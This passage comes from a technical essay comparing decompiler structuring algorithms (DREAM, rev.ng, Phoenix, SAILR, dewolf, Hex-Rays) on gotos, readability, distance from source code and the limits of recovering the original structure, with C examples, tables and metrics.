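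The example now tests `x` twice, which is safe only if `A` leaves `x` unchanged. DREAM therefore checks whether anything could change the variables in a repeated condition. It looks for assignments and function calls between the two tests, and for any place in the function that takes the address of one of these variables, since code elsewhere could then change it through a pointer. If a change is possible, DREAM saves the result of the first test in a Boolean variable.

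```c
bool c0 = x;
if (!c0) A();
if (c0 && y) B(); else C();
D();
```

radare's *GSoC 2018* (2018), which describes a separate implementation of DREAM's algorithm, gives an output of exactly this form.

### Loops without gotos

DREAM structures inner loops before outer ones. For each loop, it collects the loop's nodes, turns every exit into a `break`, and structures the body as a region without loops. It then puts the body inside `while (1)` and applies six rules until none matches.

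| What the body of the endless loop looks like | What DREAM turns the loop into |
|---|---|
| Starts with `if (c) break;` | `while (!c)` around the rest of the body |
| Ends with `if (c) break;` | `do ... while (!c)` around the rest of the body |
| Ends with `if (c) S`, with no `break` before it | An endless loop with a `do ... while (!c)` inside, followed by `S` |
| Always leaves the loop at its last statement | A plain sequence, because the body runs only once |
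| Is `if (c) S else T`, with `break`s only in `T` | An endless loop with `while (c) S` inside, followed by `T` |
| Is `if (c) S else T`, with `break`s only in `S` | An endless loop with `while (!c) T` inside, followed by `S` |

Two rules can change a loop considerably. Suppose a programmer wrote this:

```c
while (1) {
    if (c) {
        S();
    } else {
        T();
        if (!d) break;
    }
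}
```

The fifth row of the table moves `S` into a loop of its own. The body then ends with `if (!d) break;`, so the second row applies as well, and DREAM prints:

```c
do {
    while (c) S();
    T();
} while (d);
```

Both versions perform the same tests and actions in the same order, but one loop has become two. DREAM would produce the same code if the programmer had written two nested loops, so the reader can't tell from that code which version was in the source.

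Yakdan and colleagues compare DREAM with Hex-Rays on a small loop that they wrote for the purpose. With simpler names, Hex-Rays prints the following:

```c
int count = 0;
while (a > 1) {
    if (count > 10) goto done;
again:
    printf("inside");
    ++count;
    --a;
}
if (count <= 100) goto again;
done:
printf("end");
```

One goto jumps out of the loop and the other jumps back into the middle of it. DREAM instead computes the condition under which execution leaves the loop, which is `(a <= 1 && count > 100) || (a > 1 && count > 10)`. The body of the endless loop starts with a `break` under this condition, so the first rule in the table turns it into a `while` with the opposite condition:

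```c
int count = 0;
while ((a <= 1 && count <= 100) || (a > 1 && count <= 10)) {
    printf("inside");
    ++count;
    --a;
}
printf("end");
```

The reader can now see fairly easily that the limit on `count` is 10 while `a` is greater than 1 and 100 after that. A programmer could also have written `while (count <= (a > 1 ? 10 : 100))`, which behaves the same as the other two versions but selects the limit first and then makes a single comparison.

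The rules require a loop to have one entry and one place where execution continues afterwards. When a loop has several entries, DREAM adds a structural variable that records which entry was used, much like `skip` in the previous section. When a loop leads to several places, DREAM sends all its exits to one point after the loop and adds tests there to select where execution continues. DREAM copies no code in either case, which Yakdan and colleagues see as an advantage because copying makes the output longer.

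Yakdan's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation* (2018), describes DREAM at greater length and argues that it never needs a goto. The argument relies on an earlier result by Williams that five basic shapes underlie all unstructured flowcharts: a branch into or out of the middle of an `if`, a loop with several exits, a loop with several entries, overlapping loops, and parallel loops that share a starting node. DREAM can restructure each of them, so it removes gotos even when the original source code used them.

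### The same behaviour without the programmer's gotos

Yakdan and colleagues tested whether restructuring preserves behaviour, again on coreutils. They built the control-flow graphs from source code instead of binaries, so that any failure would come from the structuring algorithm and not from another phase such as type inference. They then replaced the original functions with DREAM's versions, compiled the programs and ran the tests.

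The source had 1,738 functions with 219 gotos. The tool that built the graphs made errors on 208 functions, so Yakdan and colleagues left those out. The remaining 1,530 functions contained 129 gotos. After restructuring they contained none, and the programs passed all the tests.

The source was available, so we can be certain that the structure changed. Someone who read only DREAM's version would conclude that the coreutils programmers never used a goto in these functions, but they used 129. Like the dispatch loop, though, DREAM's version keeps the actions and their order and changes only the tests and constructs around them.

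The tests cover only some inputs, so passing them doesn't prove equivalence. The 208 missing functions made up 12% of the total but contained 41% of the gotos (90 of 219), so the experiment left out many of the functions with the most unusual control flow.

A separate experiment compared three decompilers on coreutils binaries. Many of these programs contain the same library functions, so Yakdan and colleagues removed duplicates. That left 1,821 functions that all three decompilers could handle.

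| | DREAM | Phoenix | Hex-Rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gotos | 0 | 4,231 | 2,949 |
| Lines of code | 107,000 | 164,000 | 135,000 |
| Functions with the shortest output, including ties | 75.2% | 0.7% | 31.3% |

DREAM's code was about a fifth shorter in total than that of Hex-Rays, even though DREAM adds conditions and variables that can lengthen code. The results on malware were similar. For the Zeus sample, DREAM produced 42,000 lines with no gotos, while Hex-Rays produced 53,000 lines.

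### What a goto count measures

Schwartz and colleagues proposed counting gotos as a measure of quality, alongside correctness. A program can count them, which makes it easy to compare decompilers. They argue that code with fewer gotos is easier for people to understand and for other programs to analyse. For example, a bug-finding tool can recognise that `while (i < 10)` keeps `i` within a list of ten elements, but may miss this if the same loop is written with gotos. For the claim about people, they cite the 1968 letter "Go To Statement Considered Harmful", in which Dijkstra argues the point but doesn't test it.

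The number of gotos depends heavily on which functions are included. Schwartz and colleagues included only functions whose decompiled code could be recompiled. When Yakdan and colleagues applied the same restriction to the functions without duplicates, 785 were left. Phoenix produced 31 gotos in these, and Hex-Rays produced 28. On all 1,821 functions, Phoenix produced 4,231. The recompilable functions are evidently much simpler than the others, so a low count on them is weak evidence of how well a decompiler handles difficult code.

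Code with no gotos can also be hard to read, as the dispatch loop from the previous section shows. And counting gotos treats the programmer's own as defects along with the spurious ones, so by this measure DREAM's version of coreutils is better than the source. When Basque and colleagues later measured how close decompiled code is to the source, their own algorithm did markedly better than DREAM.

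### Copying code: rev.ng's combing

The decompiler that Gussoni and colleagues built on the rev.ng framework in 2020 also prints no gotos. According to *dewolf* (Enders, Behner and colleagues, 2022), Gussoni and colleagues see tangled paths as the main obstacle to readable output and "comb" the graph by copying nodes until the paths separate. A node can be a single block or a whole region that the algorithm has already structured.

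Copying `C` in the running example separates its paths:

```c
if (x) {
    if (y) B(); else C();
} else {
    A();
    C();
}
D();
```

Each path through this code is easy to follow. The program tests `x` only once, so the decompiler doesn't need to save the result in a Boolean, even if `A` changes `x`. However, `C` now appears twice, which is harmless if `C` is a single call, but it could be a hundred lines with loops inside.

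To limit this, rev.ng's decompiler adds a step called untangling before combing where necessary. Untangling copies particular paths that lead to the function's exit, so that combing has fewer nodes to copy. The decompiler also uses structural variables in some places.

Enders and colleagues chose DREAM's approach over untangling for their decompiler, dewolf, because untangling still can't prevent large blocks from being duplicated. Starting from a method that copies nothing also lets them decide later where a copy would help. But they doubt that a general rule can determine when copied code is better than more complex control flow, since this may depend on the function and on the reader's taste.

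Both approaches produce code with no gotos. But for the running example, one prints `C` once and tests `x` twice, while the other prints `C` twice and tests `x` once. At most one can match the source, and the control-flow graph doesn't show which.

### Do analysts work better with this code?

The case for goto-free decompilers depends on whether they help analysts. Yakdan points out that earlier work relied on measures such as the number of gotos without testing whether those measures matter to people. Yakdan and colleagues therefore ran a user study, published in 2016.

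The study used DREAM++, an extended version of DREAM with many small readability improvements. It simplifies conditions and loops, removes unnecessary variables, writes list accesses as `a[i]` instead of pointer arithmetic, and names variables after how the code uses them. In one malware function, DREAM produced a `do ... while` loop inside an `if` that tested the same condition, and DREAM++ replaced both with a single `for` loop. These changes were meant to make decompiled code easier to understand by making it resemble what a human programmer would write, which is a different goal from recovering what the original programmer wrote.

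The participants were 21 students who had taken a course on malware analysis and 9 professional analysts. Each answered questions about what six functions from real malware, including Stuxnet, did. To avoid choosing functions that favoured DREAM++, the researchers asked three independent analysts to supply code from their own work. Each participant saw two functions from each of the three decompilers, without knowing which had produced which. The researchers varied the order so that practice and tiredness would affect all three decompilers equally. They counted a task as solved if the participant scored more than 70%.

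| | DREAM++ | DREAM | Hex-Rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: average score | 70.2 | 50.8 | 37.9 |
| Students: tasks solved, out of 42 | 30 | 16 | 11 |
| Professionals: average score | 84.7 | 79.2 | 61.4 |
| Professionals: tasks solved, out of 18 | 15 | 15 | 9 |

The students did much better with DREAM++ than with either of the other decompilers, and the differences were statistically significant. The professionals also did better with DREAM++, but with only nine people the differences could have arisen by chance. Both groups gave DREAM++ clearly higher ratings when they saw the three outputs side by side. Yakdan sums up the study by saying that participants solved three times as many tasks with DREAM++ as with Hex-Rays. That is roughly right for the students, but the professionals solved 15 tasks with DREAM++ and 9 with Hex-Rays.

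The results are limited evidence that removing gotos helps. Neither DREAM nor DREAM++ produces gotos, yet the students solved almost twice as many tasks with DREAM++, so much of its advantage must come from its other improvements. Comparing DREAM with Hex-Rays would better test the effect of removing gotos, although those two also differ in other ways. The students solved 16 tasks with DREAM and 11 with Hex-Rays, but the researchers ran significance tests only on comparisons that involved DREAM++. They also scored the answers themselves and could often tell which decompiler a participant had used, because the answers mentioned variable names and loops.

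A small trial before the main study offers some more direct evidence on gotos. Two students thought aloud while they worked with code from DREAM++ and Hex-Rays. One found it confusing that Hex-Rays' gotos jumped out of a loop and then back into it, and said the DREAM++ code could simply be read from top to bottom.

Three later surveys by Enders and colleagues, with 135 complete responses in total, suggest that decompilers could depart even further from the structure of the machine code. In the last survey, more than four out of five participants ranked dewolf's version of a function above other decompilers' versions. The ranking covered only one function, but dewolf's results were best where it departed from the layout of the machine code. Most decompilers, for example, print a `switch` only if the machine code contains a jump table, a list of addresses that compilers often create for a `switch`.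 Enders and colleagues think that bolder choices would make code more readable while preserving its behaviour. They also recommend letting users adjust the output, because preferences differ.

None of these studies compared the decompiled malware with its source code, and for their purpose they didn't need to. The participants in the 2016 study answered questions about what each function did, and any correct decompilation contains enough information to answer those. Asking whether the malware's programmer wrote one loop or two would have required the source. The code from DREAM++ would have suggested a clear answer, but the number of loops could have come from the decompiler's rules rather than from the programmer.

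## Measuring distance from the source and undoing compiler optimisations, 2024

Basque and colleagues argued in 2024 that a decompiler should produce code as close as possible to the source, rather than trying to eliminate every goto as DREAM and rev.ng do. In their view, it should keep any goto the programmer wrote and remove only the spurious ones. They built a structuring algorithm called SAILR on this principle, and also developed a way to measure how far decompiled code is from its source.

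The argument for SAILR assumes that popular, well-maintained projects have good source code, so decompiled code will be good if it resembles the source. It also depends on the claim that spurious gotos arise because compilers rearrange a program while optimising it. A structuring algorithm that doesn't account for these rearrangements has to express their results with gotos, extra conditions or copied code. SAILR tries to undo the rearrangements.

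### One function, four versions

Basque and colleagues adapted their main example from the Linux kernel's job scheduler. With shortened names, the source looks like this:

```c
int schedule_job(int next, int fast, int mode) {
    if (next && fast) {
        complete();
        if (mode == EARLY) goto cleanup;
        start_next();
    }
    refresh();
    if (fast) unlock();
cleanup:
    complete();
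    log_all();
    return status(fast);
}
```

The programmer meant this goto. It takes the function straight to its final steps when there is a reason to stop early.

Basque and colleagues compiled the function with GCC 9.5, a widely used C compiler, at its O2 optimisation level, then decompiled it with DREAM, Phoenix and SAILR. The listings below use the source's variable names, and each one continues with the last three lines of the source.

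```c
/* DREAM */
if (next && fast) {
    complete();
    if (mode != EARLY) {
        start_next();
        refresh();
    }
}
if (!next || !fast) refresh();
if (fast && (!next || mode != EARLY)) unlock();

/* Phoenix */
if (next && fast) {
    complete();
    if (mode == EARLY) goto cleanup;
    start_next();
    refresh();
    goto L1;
}
refresh();
if (!fast) goto cleanup;
L1:
unlock();
cleanup:

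/* SAILR */
if (next && fast) {
    complete();
    if (mode == EARLY) goto cleanup;
    start_next();
}
refresh();
if (fast) unlock();
cleanup:
```

The function's behaviour depends on three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight cases. The table lists the calls made before the final `complete()`, `log_all()` and `status(fast)`.

| `next` | `fast` | `mode == EARLY` | Calls before the shared ending |
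|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | `complete` |
| yes | yes | no | `complete`, `start_next`, `refresh`, `unlock` |
| yes | no | yes | `refresh` |
| yes | no | no | `refresh` |
| no | yes | yes | `refresh`, `unlock` |
| no | yes | no | `refresh`, `unlock` |
| no | no | yes | `refresh` |
| no | no | no | `refresh` |

All four versions make these calls in this order. In the fifth row, for example, the first `if` in DREAM's version fails because `next` is false. The second `if` succeeds for the same reason and calls `refresh`. The last condition holds because `fast` is true and `next` is false, so `unlock` follows. The called functions can't change `next`, `fast` or `mode`, which are local to `schedule_job`. DREAM's version can test `EARLY` twice, so `EARLY` must also keep its value. If it does, the four versions are trace equivalent, and their behaviour gives no reason to prefer one of them.

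They are organised quite differently. The source calls `refresh` in one place, but DREAM and Phoenix call it in two. DREAM also replaces the programmer's early exit with conditions in two places, which a reader has to combine to see that the exit skips everything up to the ending. Phoenix keeps the programmer's goto and adds two spurious ones. SAILR's version matches the source statement for statement.

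Basque and colleagues scored the versions on four measures, including cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function, and graph edit distance, which measures how far a version's control-flow graph is from the source's.

| | Source | DREAM | Phoenix | SAILR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotos | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Lines of code | 19 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
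| Graph edit distance | 0 | 21 | 2 | 0 |

As with coreutils, DREAM's version has fewer gotos than the source. DREAM's and SAILR's versions are both shorter than the source. Phoenix's version has the same cyclomatic complexity as SAILR's, although only SAILR recovered the source's structure. Of the four measures, only graph edit distance compares a version with the source directly.

### Counting edits between graphs

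The graph edit distance between two graphs is the smallest number of nodes and arrows that must be added or removed to turn one into the other. In the source's graph, an arrow leads from `start_next` to the block that calls `refresh` and tests `fast`. In Phoenix's graph, the block with `start_next` contains its own call to `refresh`, and its arrow leads directly to `unlock`. Phoenix scores 2 because removing one arrow and adding another makes the graphs match.

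Phoenix's two spurious gotos add nothing else to the distance. A control-flow graph doesn't record whether an arrow came from a goto, an `if` or a loop, so the goto-only version of `sum_positive` in the background section would be at distance zero from the version with a `for` loop. Graph edit distance penalises DREAM's extra tests, but replacing gotos with proper constructs doesn't reduce it.

A goto count has the opposite weakness, because it ignores where the gotos are. In their conference slides, Basque and colleagues also show what Hex-Rays printed for this function:

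```c
if (!next || !fast) {
    refresh();
    if (!fast) goto cleanup;
    goto L1;
}
complete();
if (mode != EARLY) {
    start_next();
    refresh();
L1:
    unlock();
}
cleanup:
```

This version has two gotos, so its count is closer to the source's than Phoenix's is. But neither is the goto the programmer wrote, which has become an ordinary `if`.

### Where spurious gotos come from

To find what causes gotos that were not in the source, Basque and colleagues compiled 1,150 functions from Coreutils with GCC at O2 and decompiled them with Hex-Rays, whose output contained 3,002 gotos. GCC can save a copy of the program after each optimisation step. For each function with extra gotos, they noted where the gotos were and searched the saved copies for the step that had caused them. They then switched that optimisation off and checked that the goto disappeared. They needed undocumented options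 meant for GCC's developers to switch some optimisations off completely.

They attribute the gotos to nine transformations. The table shows how many gotos remained as they switched off seven of these one by one, keeping the earlier ones off.

| Transformation switched off | What GCC does in it | Gotos left |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 3,002 |
| Jump threading | copies code to skip a test whose result is already known | 2,121 |
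| Common subexpression elimination | keeps one copy of a repeated expression and jumps to it | 1,790 |
| Switch conversion | simplifies a `switch` whose cases only assign values | 1,765 |
| Cross jumping | merges identical code from different places | 1,046 |
| Software thread cache reordering | copies code to keep frequently used paths together | 708 |
| Loop header optimisations | moves tests so that a loop doesn't repeat them needlessly | 629 |
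| Built-in inlining | replaces calls such as `strcmp` with optimised code | 602 |

Jump threading and cross jumping account for 1,600 of the 3,002 gotos, although switching the optimisations off in a different order could have divided the total somewhat differently. Basque and colleagues attribute about 17% of spurious gotos to transformations that GCC applies even when the user asks for no optimisation.

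Two causes are missing from the table. The first is switch lowering, which GCC has no option to disable. It turns a `switch` into a series of comparisons, a jump table or tests on individual bits. The second is the decompiler's failure to recognise calls to functions that never return, such as `exit`. GCC generates no path from these calls to the code after them. A decompiler that treats them as ordinary calls adds an arrow that the program can never follow, and the arrow may become a goto. A list of such functions isn't enough. The standard library function `error`, for example, returns only if its first argument is 0, so SAILR's decompiler checks that argument at every call.

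### Jump threading and how SAILR reverses it

Jump threading saves a test by copying code. In this example, `P`, `Q` and `R` are any actions that leave `a` and `b` unchanged.

```c
/* source */
if (a && b) P();
Q();
if (b) R();

/* after jump threading */
if (a && b) {
    P();
    Q();
    goto at_R;
}
Q();
if (b) {
at_R:
    R();
}
```

If `a && b` is true, then `b` is true, so the second test is unnecessary on that path. GCC therefore gives the path its own copy of `Q` and jumps past the test. In `schedule_job`, GCC likewise copied the call to `refresh` so that the program skips the second test of `fast` when `next && fast` is true. DREAM and Phoenix both printed the copy, which is in the machine code.

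SAILR reverses jump threading in four steps:

1. It structures the function once to see where gotos appear, and searches only around those places.
2. It looks for two identical pieces of code. For two calls to count as identical, they must call the same function with arguments stored in the same places. SAILR then extends the match to neighbouring statements as far as it can. Both pieces must lead to the same place, at least one of them by a goto.
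3. It merges the two pieces and redirects the paths that led to either of them.
4. It adds tests after the merged piece so that execution continues where it would have gone before.

In the example, SAILR finds the two calls to `Q` and merges them. Execution used to reach `R` from the first copy whenever `a && b` was true, and from the second copy if `b` was true. The reaching condition of `R` after the merge is therefore

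$$(a \wedge b) \vee \big(\neg(a \wedge b) \wedge b\big) = b,$$

where $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". The test simplifies to `if (b)`, the goto disappears, and the code is the same as the source. DREAM also uses reaching conditions, but it computes them for the optimised graph, where `Q` already appears twice.

### Cross jumping and the programmer's gotos

Cross jumping shortens the machine code by merging copies.

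```c
/* source */
if (!a) return -1;
P();
if (!b) return -1;
Q();
return 1;

/* after cross jumping */
if (!a) goto fail;
P();
if (!b) {
fail:
    r = -1;
    goto out;
}
Q();
r = 1;
out:
return r;
```

The source returns -1 in two places. GCC keeps one and makes the other path jump to it. All paths share one final `return`.

To reverse this, SAILR replaces a remaining goto with a copy of the code it leads to, copying until the path forks or the function ends. If the copied path ends in a `return`, the goto is certain to disappear. Here SAILR would replace `goto fail` with a copy of `r = -1; return r;`, which is equivalent to the programmer's `return -1`. SAILR has to do this after its other reversals, since otherwise it could again duplicate code they had just merged.

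The method would work just as well on a goto that the programmer wrote. In `schedule_job`, SAILR could replace `goto cleanup` with a copy of the last three lines, and the code would still behave correctly. To avoid this, SAILR limits how much code it copies for jumps to the end of a function. Basque and colleagues chose the limit to imitate the compiler, but they call it arbitrary. It allows the common `goto cleanup` style to survive. SAILR therefore keeps a goto because of a rule about copying, without direct evidence that a programmer wrote it.

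### Several optimisations at once

One optimisation can make another harder to detect. The Coreutils program `fmt`, which reformats text, lets users set a maximum line width and a goal width. GCC used jump threading to copy the call that reads the goal width. One of the copies runs only when the user has not set a maximum, so GCC replaced the variable `max_width` in that copy with its default value of 75. Because the two calls differ, a search for identical code misses them.

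SAILR finds that the calls differ only in that one has a variable where the other has a constant. It checks whether the variable could have any other value on that path. The variable can't, so SAILR puts it back in place of the constant, and the copies match and can be merged. SAILR has to undo the optimisations in the reverse of the order GCC applied them.

SAILR's output has the same arrangement of `if`s as the source, except that two branches are swapped. The source calculates a default goal width with the factor `2 * (100 - LEEWAY) + 1`, where `LEEWAY` is a named constant. GCC evaluated this factor during compilation, so SAILR prints 187, and a reader can't tell from the output where the number came from.

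SAILR also rebuilds `switch` statements. In a function that handles command-line options, Hex-Rays printed nested `if`s with several gotos to a shared default case, while SAILR printed one `switch`, as in the source, but with the cases in a different order.

### Comparing whole packages

A proper test needs thousands of functions, and exact graph edit distance is too slow for that. Computing it is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in general. Basque and colleagues found it usually impractical for graphs with more than 12 nodes, so they designed an approximation called control-flow graph edit distance (CFGED).

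CFGED divides both graphs into nested regions with one entry and one exit. It matches regions in the decompiled code with regions in the source by using the compiler's record of which source line each instruction came from. The decompiler itself never sees this record. CFGED then calculates the distance between the innermost pair of regions, collapses each of them into a single node, and moves outwards. The total is the sum over all pairs:

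$$\mathrm{CFGED}(G_1, G_2) = \sum_i \mathrm{GED}(R_{1,i}, R_{2,i}),$$

where $R_{1,i}$ and $R_{2,i}$ are the $i$th pair of matched regions. Each comparison also includes the arrows that leave the regions. In one small worked example, the first round contributes 4 edits and the second 3, and the total of 7 equals the exact distance. For regions that are too large, CFGED uses an approximate distance instead.

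Basque and colleagues checked CFGED on 506 Coreutils functions with fewer than 12 nodes. CFGED gave the exact distance for 64% of them and overestimated the rest. For example, DREAM's version of `schedule_job` has a CFGED of 38, but its exact distance is 21.

They then compared six structuring methods on 7,355 functions from 26 popular Debian Linux packages, including bash, grep and tar. They compiled everything with GCC at O2 but turned off inlining, so the test doesn't cover inlined functions.

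| | Source | SAILR | Hex-Rays | Ghidra | Phoenix | DREAM | rev.ng |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotos | 1,367 | 2,673 | 6,115 | 6,575 | 8,497 | 0 | 0 |
| Boolean operators | 6,180 | 3,980 | 4,279 | 4,850 | 2,685 | 43,661 | 2,003 |
| Function calls | 53,995 | 52,558 | 52,508 | 53,202 | 51,167 | 51,204 | 166,798 |
| Average CFGED | 0 | 22.64 | 22.52 | 25.50 | 22.64 | 45.99 | 71.29 |
| Median CFGED | 0 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

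On average, the output of the two methods that print no gotos is much further from the source than that of the methods that allow them. DREAM copies conditions, which leaves its output with seven times as many Boolean operators (such as `&&` and `||`) as the source. rev.ng copies code, which leaves three times as many function calls. rev.ng's median score is 8, the same as for SAILR and Hex-Rays, so its average of 71 must come largely from a minority of functions with excessive copying.

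### Fewer gotos at the same distance

SAILR printed fewer than half as many gotos as Hex-Rays, but Hex-Rays was closer to the source by about 0.12 CFGED edits per function. Phoenix printed more than three times as many gotos as SAILR and had the same average distance. Basque and colleagues describe SAILR as a marked improvement on earlier work by their new measure. That is true compared with DREAM and rev.ng, and to a lesser extent Ghidra. For Hex-Rays and Phoenix, the results support only the weaker claim that SAILR removes gotos without making the structure less like the source.

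The comparison with Phoenix is the most informative because SAILR extends it. The documentation of angr, the open-source analysis platform that includes SAILR, lists three additions. SAILR structures a function repeatedly so that it can react to its own output, reverses optimisations, and chooses more carefully which arrows to turn into gotos. In a separate test on 953 Coreutils functions, Basque and colleagues compared SAILR with and without the reversals. The reversals cut the number of gotos by more than half, from 1,410 to 666, but the measured distance (total CFGED) rose very slightly, from 40,384 to 40,489.

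This is less surprising given how the measure works. Most gotos add no edits in a graph comparison, and undoing a case of jump threading like the one in `schedule_job` removes only two. SAILR also sometimes merges code that the compiler never copied, which moves the output away from the source.

CFGED is also too imprecise to rank methods that are this close. In one graph with more than 200 nodes, it gave a distance of 306 when the exact distance was as low as 4. Large functions dominate the average because they have more nodes and arrows to get wrong. Ghidra has a worse average than Hex-Rays, SAILR and Phoenix but the best median.

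Bi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, reduce the effect of size by dividing the distance by the combined size of the two graphs:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(G_r, G_p) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\mathrm{GED}(G_r, G_p)}{|V_r| + |E_r| + |V_p| + |E_p|}\right).$$

Here $G_r$ is the source's graph, $G_p$ is the decompiled code's graph, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are their numbers of nodes and arrows. A score of 1 means that the graphs match. Bi and colleagues used this score to test GPT-5.6, a general-purpose language model, as a decompiler. Given only the assembly code, it scored 0.797, 0.858 and 0.841 on three sets of small programs. Adding Ghidra's output lowered the scores to 0.668, 0.799 and 0.769. They explain that Ghidra mainly recovers the optimised control flow, which can differ greatly from the source's. This fits Basque and colleagues' diagnosis that decompiled code differs from its source more because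 of compiler optimisations than because of the choice of constructs.

The comparison with rival methods is also uncertain, because Basque and colleagues wrote their own versions of Phoenix, DREAM and rev.ng's combing. Phoenix's code was not public, DREAM's would no longer compile, and rev.ng's decompiler crashed on most Coreutils programs. Putting the algorithms into one decompiler helps the comparison by keeping all the earlier phases the same, but it also means that the figures for DREAM describe a reimplementation by the team proposing an alternative. The team has published its code and data, so others can check the reimplementations.

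The count of Boolean operators is probably the figure most affected. DREAM depends on simplifying its conditions, and finding the simplest form of a long condition is NP-hard, so the number of operators left depends on how good the simplifier is. A better one might reduce the count of 43,661 considerably, though that is far above the source's 6,180.

### Whether the source is the right standard

In *SoK*, a 2025 review of structuring methods, Behner, Enders and Padilla question whether decompilers should aim for code close to the source. They want the most understandable output, which isn't necessarily the closest to the source. Malware's source may be badly written, or its programmer may have scrambled it on purpose before compiling it, and a perfect reconstruction would be just as hard to read. They add that a decompiler can't identify every optimisation after compilation.

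Basque and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that closeness to the source helps readers. They use data from a study by Burk and colleagues in which people tried to write C code by hand that would compile to a given binary. As 30 participants got closer to matching the binary, the average graph edit distance between their code and the source fell. This suggests that the distance tracks progress towards the original, at least on one small exercise, but it doesn't show whether people understand code better when it is closer to the source.

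The objection about bad source code matters less to someone who wants to know how the original was organised. They need a faithful copy even if the program is badly organised, and a tidier version would mislead them. But SAILR doesn't always produce a faithful copy. Behner and colleagues show a function whose source has a single `switch`, which their own decompiler, dewolf, recovers. SAILR copies the default case and the `return` too early and produces a smaller `switch` inside an `if`. In another example, dewolf recovers two nested loops from the source, while SAILR prints one endless loop. Behner and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate weaknesses, so the examples don't show how often this happens. They recommend reversing optimisations in a separate step before structuring.

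Keeping the programmer's gotos is central to SAILR's case, but the totals make its success hard to judge. On the 7,355 functions, SAILR printed 1,306 more gotos than the source has and DREAM printed 1,367 fewer, so their totals were off by almost the same amount. SAILR did much better on 802 functions from the Linux kernel, where the source has 120 gotos, SAILR printed 136, and Hex-Rays printed 311. But a total can be nearly right even if many of the individual gotos are in the wrong places, as Hex-Rays' version of `schedule_job` shows.

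Basque and colleagues also compiled their Debian packages at different optimisation levels. The results below cover 5,752 functions, whose source contains 1,000 gotos.

| Gotos printed | No optimisation | O1 | O2 | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAILR | 426 | 1,148 | 1,542 | 1,596 |
| Hex-Rays | 652 | 2,654 | 3,718 | 3,924 |

SAILR should preserve the programmer's code most easily without optimisation, because the compiler then changes the code least. Yet its output contained only 426 gotos. Even if all of them were in the source, at least 574 of the programmer's gotos are missing. At O1, SAILR could have lost a similar number and still reached its nearly perfect total of 1,148 by adding spurious gotos.

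## Whether the source structure can be recovered at all, 2025 and 2026

SAILR lost hundreds of the programmers' gotos even in code that GCC had not optimised. A better algorithm might recover more of them, but none can recover them all, because differently written programs can compile to the same machine code. When that happens, the binary doesn't show which version the programmer wrote.

### One binary, several sources

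Both of these functions repeat `step` until `done` returns something other than zero, and then call `report` and `close_all`.

```c
void report_inside(void) {
    while (1) {
        step();
        if (done()) {
            report();
            break;
        }
    }
    close_all();
}

void report_after(void) {
    do {
        step();
    } while (!done());
    report();
    close_all();
}
```

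Apart from the instructions for entering and leaving the function, a compiler can translate either one like this:

```
loop:   bl    step
        bl    done
        cbz   w0, loop
        bl    report
        bl    close_all
```

The instruction `bl` calls a function, and `cbz` jumps if a register is zero. Here the register holds the value that `done` returned. The control-flow graph has only two blocks.

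| Block | What it does | Where execution can go next |
|---|---|---|
| A | calls `step` and `done` | A if `done` returned zero, otherwise B |
| B | calls `report` and `close_all`, then returns | nowhere |

In `report_inside`, the call to `report` is part of the loop body, while in `report_after` it follows the loop. This difference can't appear in the graph, because in both functions execution never goes back from `report` to the top of the loop. A version with a label before `step()` and `if (!done()) goto again;` after it could also compile to the same code.

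No decompiler can get all of these right. Let $C$ be a compiler with fixed settings, and let $D$ be any decompiler that always gives the same output for the same binary. For two sources $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$C(s_1) = C(s_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(C(s_1)) = D(C(s_2)).$$

If the sources differ, the decompiler's single answer is wrong for at least one of them. This is true however long the decompiler runs, and whether people wrote its rules or a model learned them. Recompiling the output doesn't show which version was the original, since all three can pass Decompetition's byte-for-byte test. A decompiler can still recover what the possible sources have in common, such as the order of the calls and the fact that `step` repeats.

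Optimisation makes more sources compile to the same binary. *You can't fool the optimiser* (Godbolt, 2025) shows four differently written functions that add two numbers, one of them with a `while` loop. The compiler reduces the loop to `x + y`, and all four functions have the same internal form by the time it generates machine code.

Data types can be ambiguous too. *Superset Decompilation* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that reads two integers stored next to each other. The source declares them as the fields of a `struct`, but an array of two integers would fit the machine code equally well. A decompiler can resolve some ambiguities by examining more of the program. For example, a comparison several instructions later may show that a number is signed. Other ambiguities remain even when the decompiler examines the whole program.

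The decompiler Manifold keeps competing interpretations and chooses among them at the end, one function at a time. It picks the combination that breaks the fewest of C's type rules and uses built-in preferences only to break ties. This made 93% of the coreutils programs recompilable, but the results passed only 7% of the coreutils tests, so code that compiles can still be badly wrong.

### Four problems for every structuring algorithm

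Behner and colleagues look at a different difficulty in their 2025 review. They argue that even their own goal, the most readable output, is out of reach in practice. Every structuring algorithm has to solve four problems:

1. It must recognise which parts of the graph correspond directly to a C construct.
2. For the other parts, it must choose between gotos, copied code, copied conditions and structural variables.
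3. It must decide which part to structure first, because each choice changes what is left.
4. It must finish in a reasonable time on real programs.

The solutions interfere with each other. Copying a `return` early may simplify one part of the graph but break up a `switch` that the algorithm would have found later. An algorithm that neither copies code nor prints gotos may have to handle a region of over 100 nodes at once, and the conditions can then take hours to compute and simplify.

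Behner and colleagues call the four problems "inherently unsolvable", but they say an algorithm with unlimited time could solve the first three. Given some measure of quality, it could try every choice in every order and keep the best result. If a function with 100 nodes led to $2^{100}$ possible results, checking each in a tenth of a nanosecond would take about $10^{15}$ days. About 70% of the samples in Malpedia, a malware collection, contain at least one function of that size. Behner and colleagues prove that an algorithm can safely ignore many choices, but too many remain to try them all.

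Even a complete search would not recover the source, because it would find the version that scores best on the chosen measure, and that version would be the same for `report_inside` and `report_after`.

### A switch split in two

The review's `switch` example shows how a decompiler can still be right. The source has cases for 2 to 6, a case for 125 and a default. One jump table for the whole range would need 124 entries, nearly all for the default, so the compiler made a table for 2 to 6 and tested for 125 separately.

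dewolf put the parts back together and printed one `switch`, as in the source. Ghidra used several gotos. With simpler names, Hex-Rays printed this:

```c
if (v > 6) {
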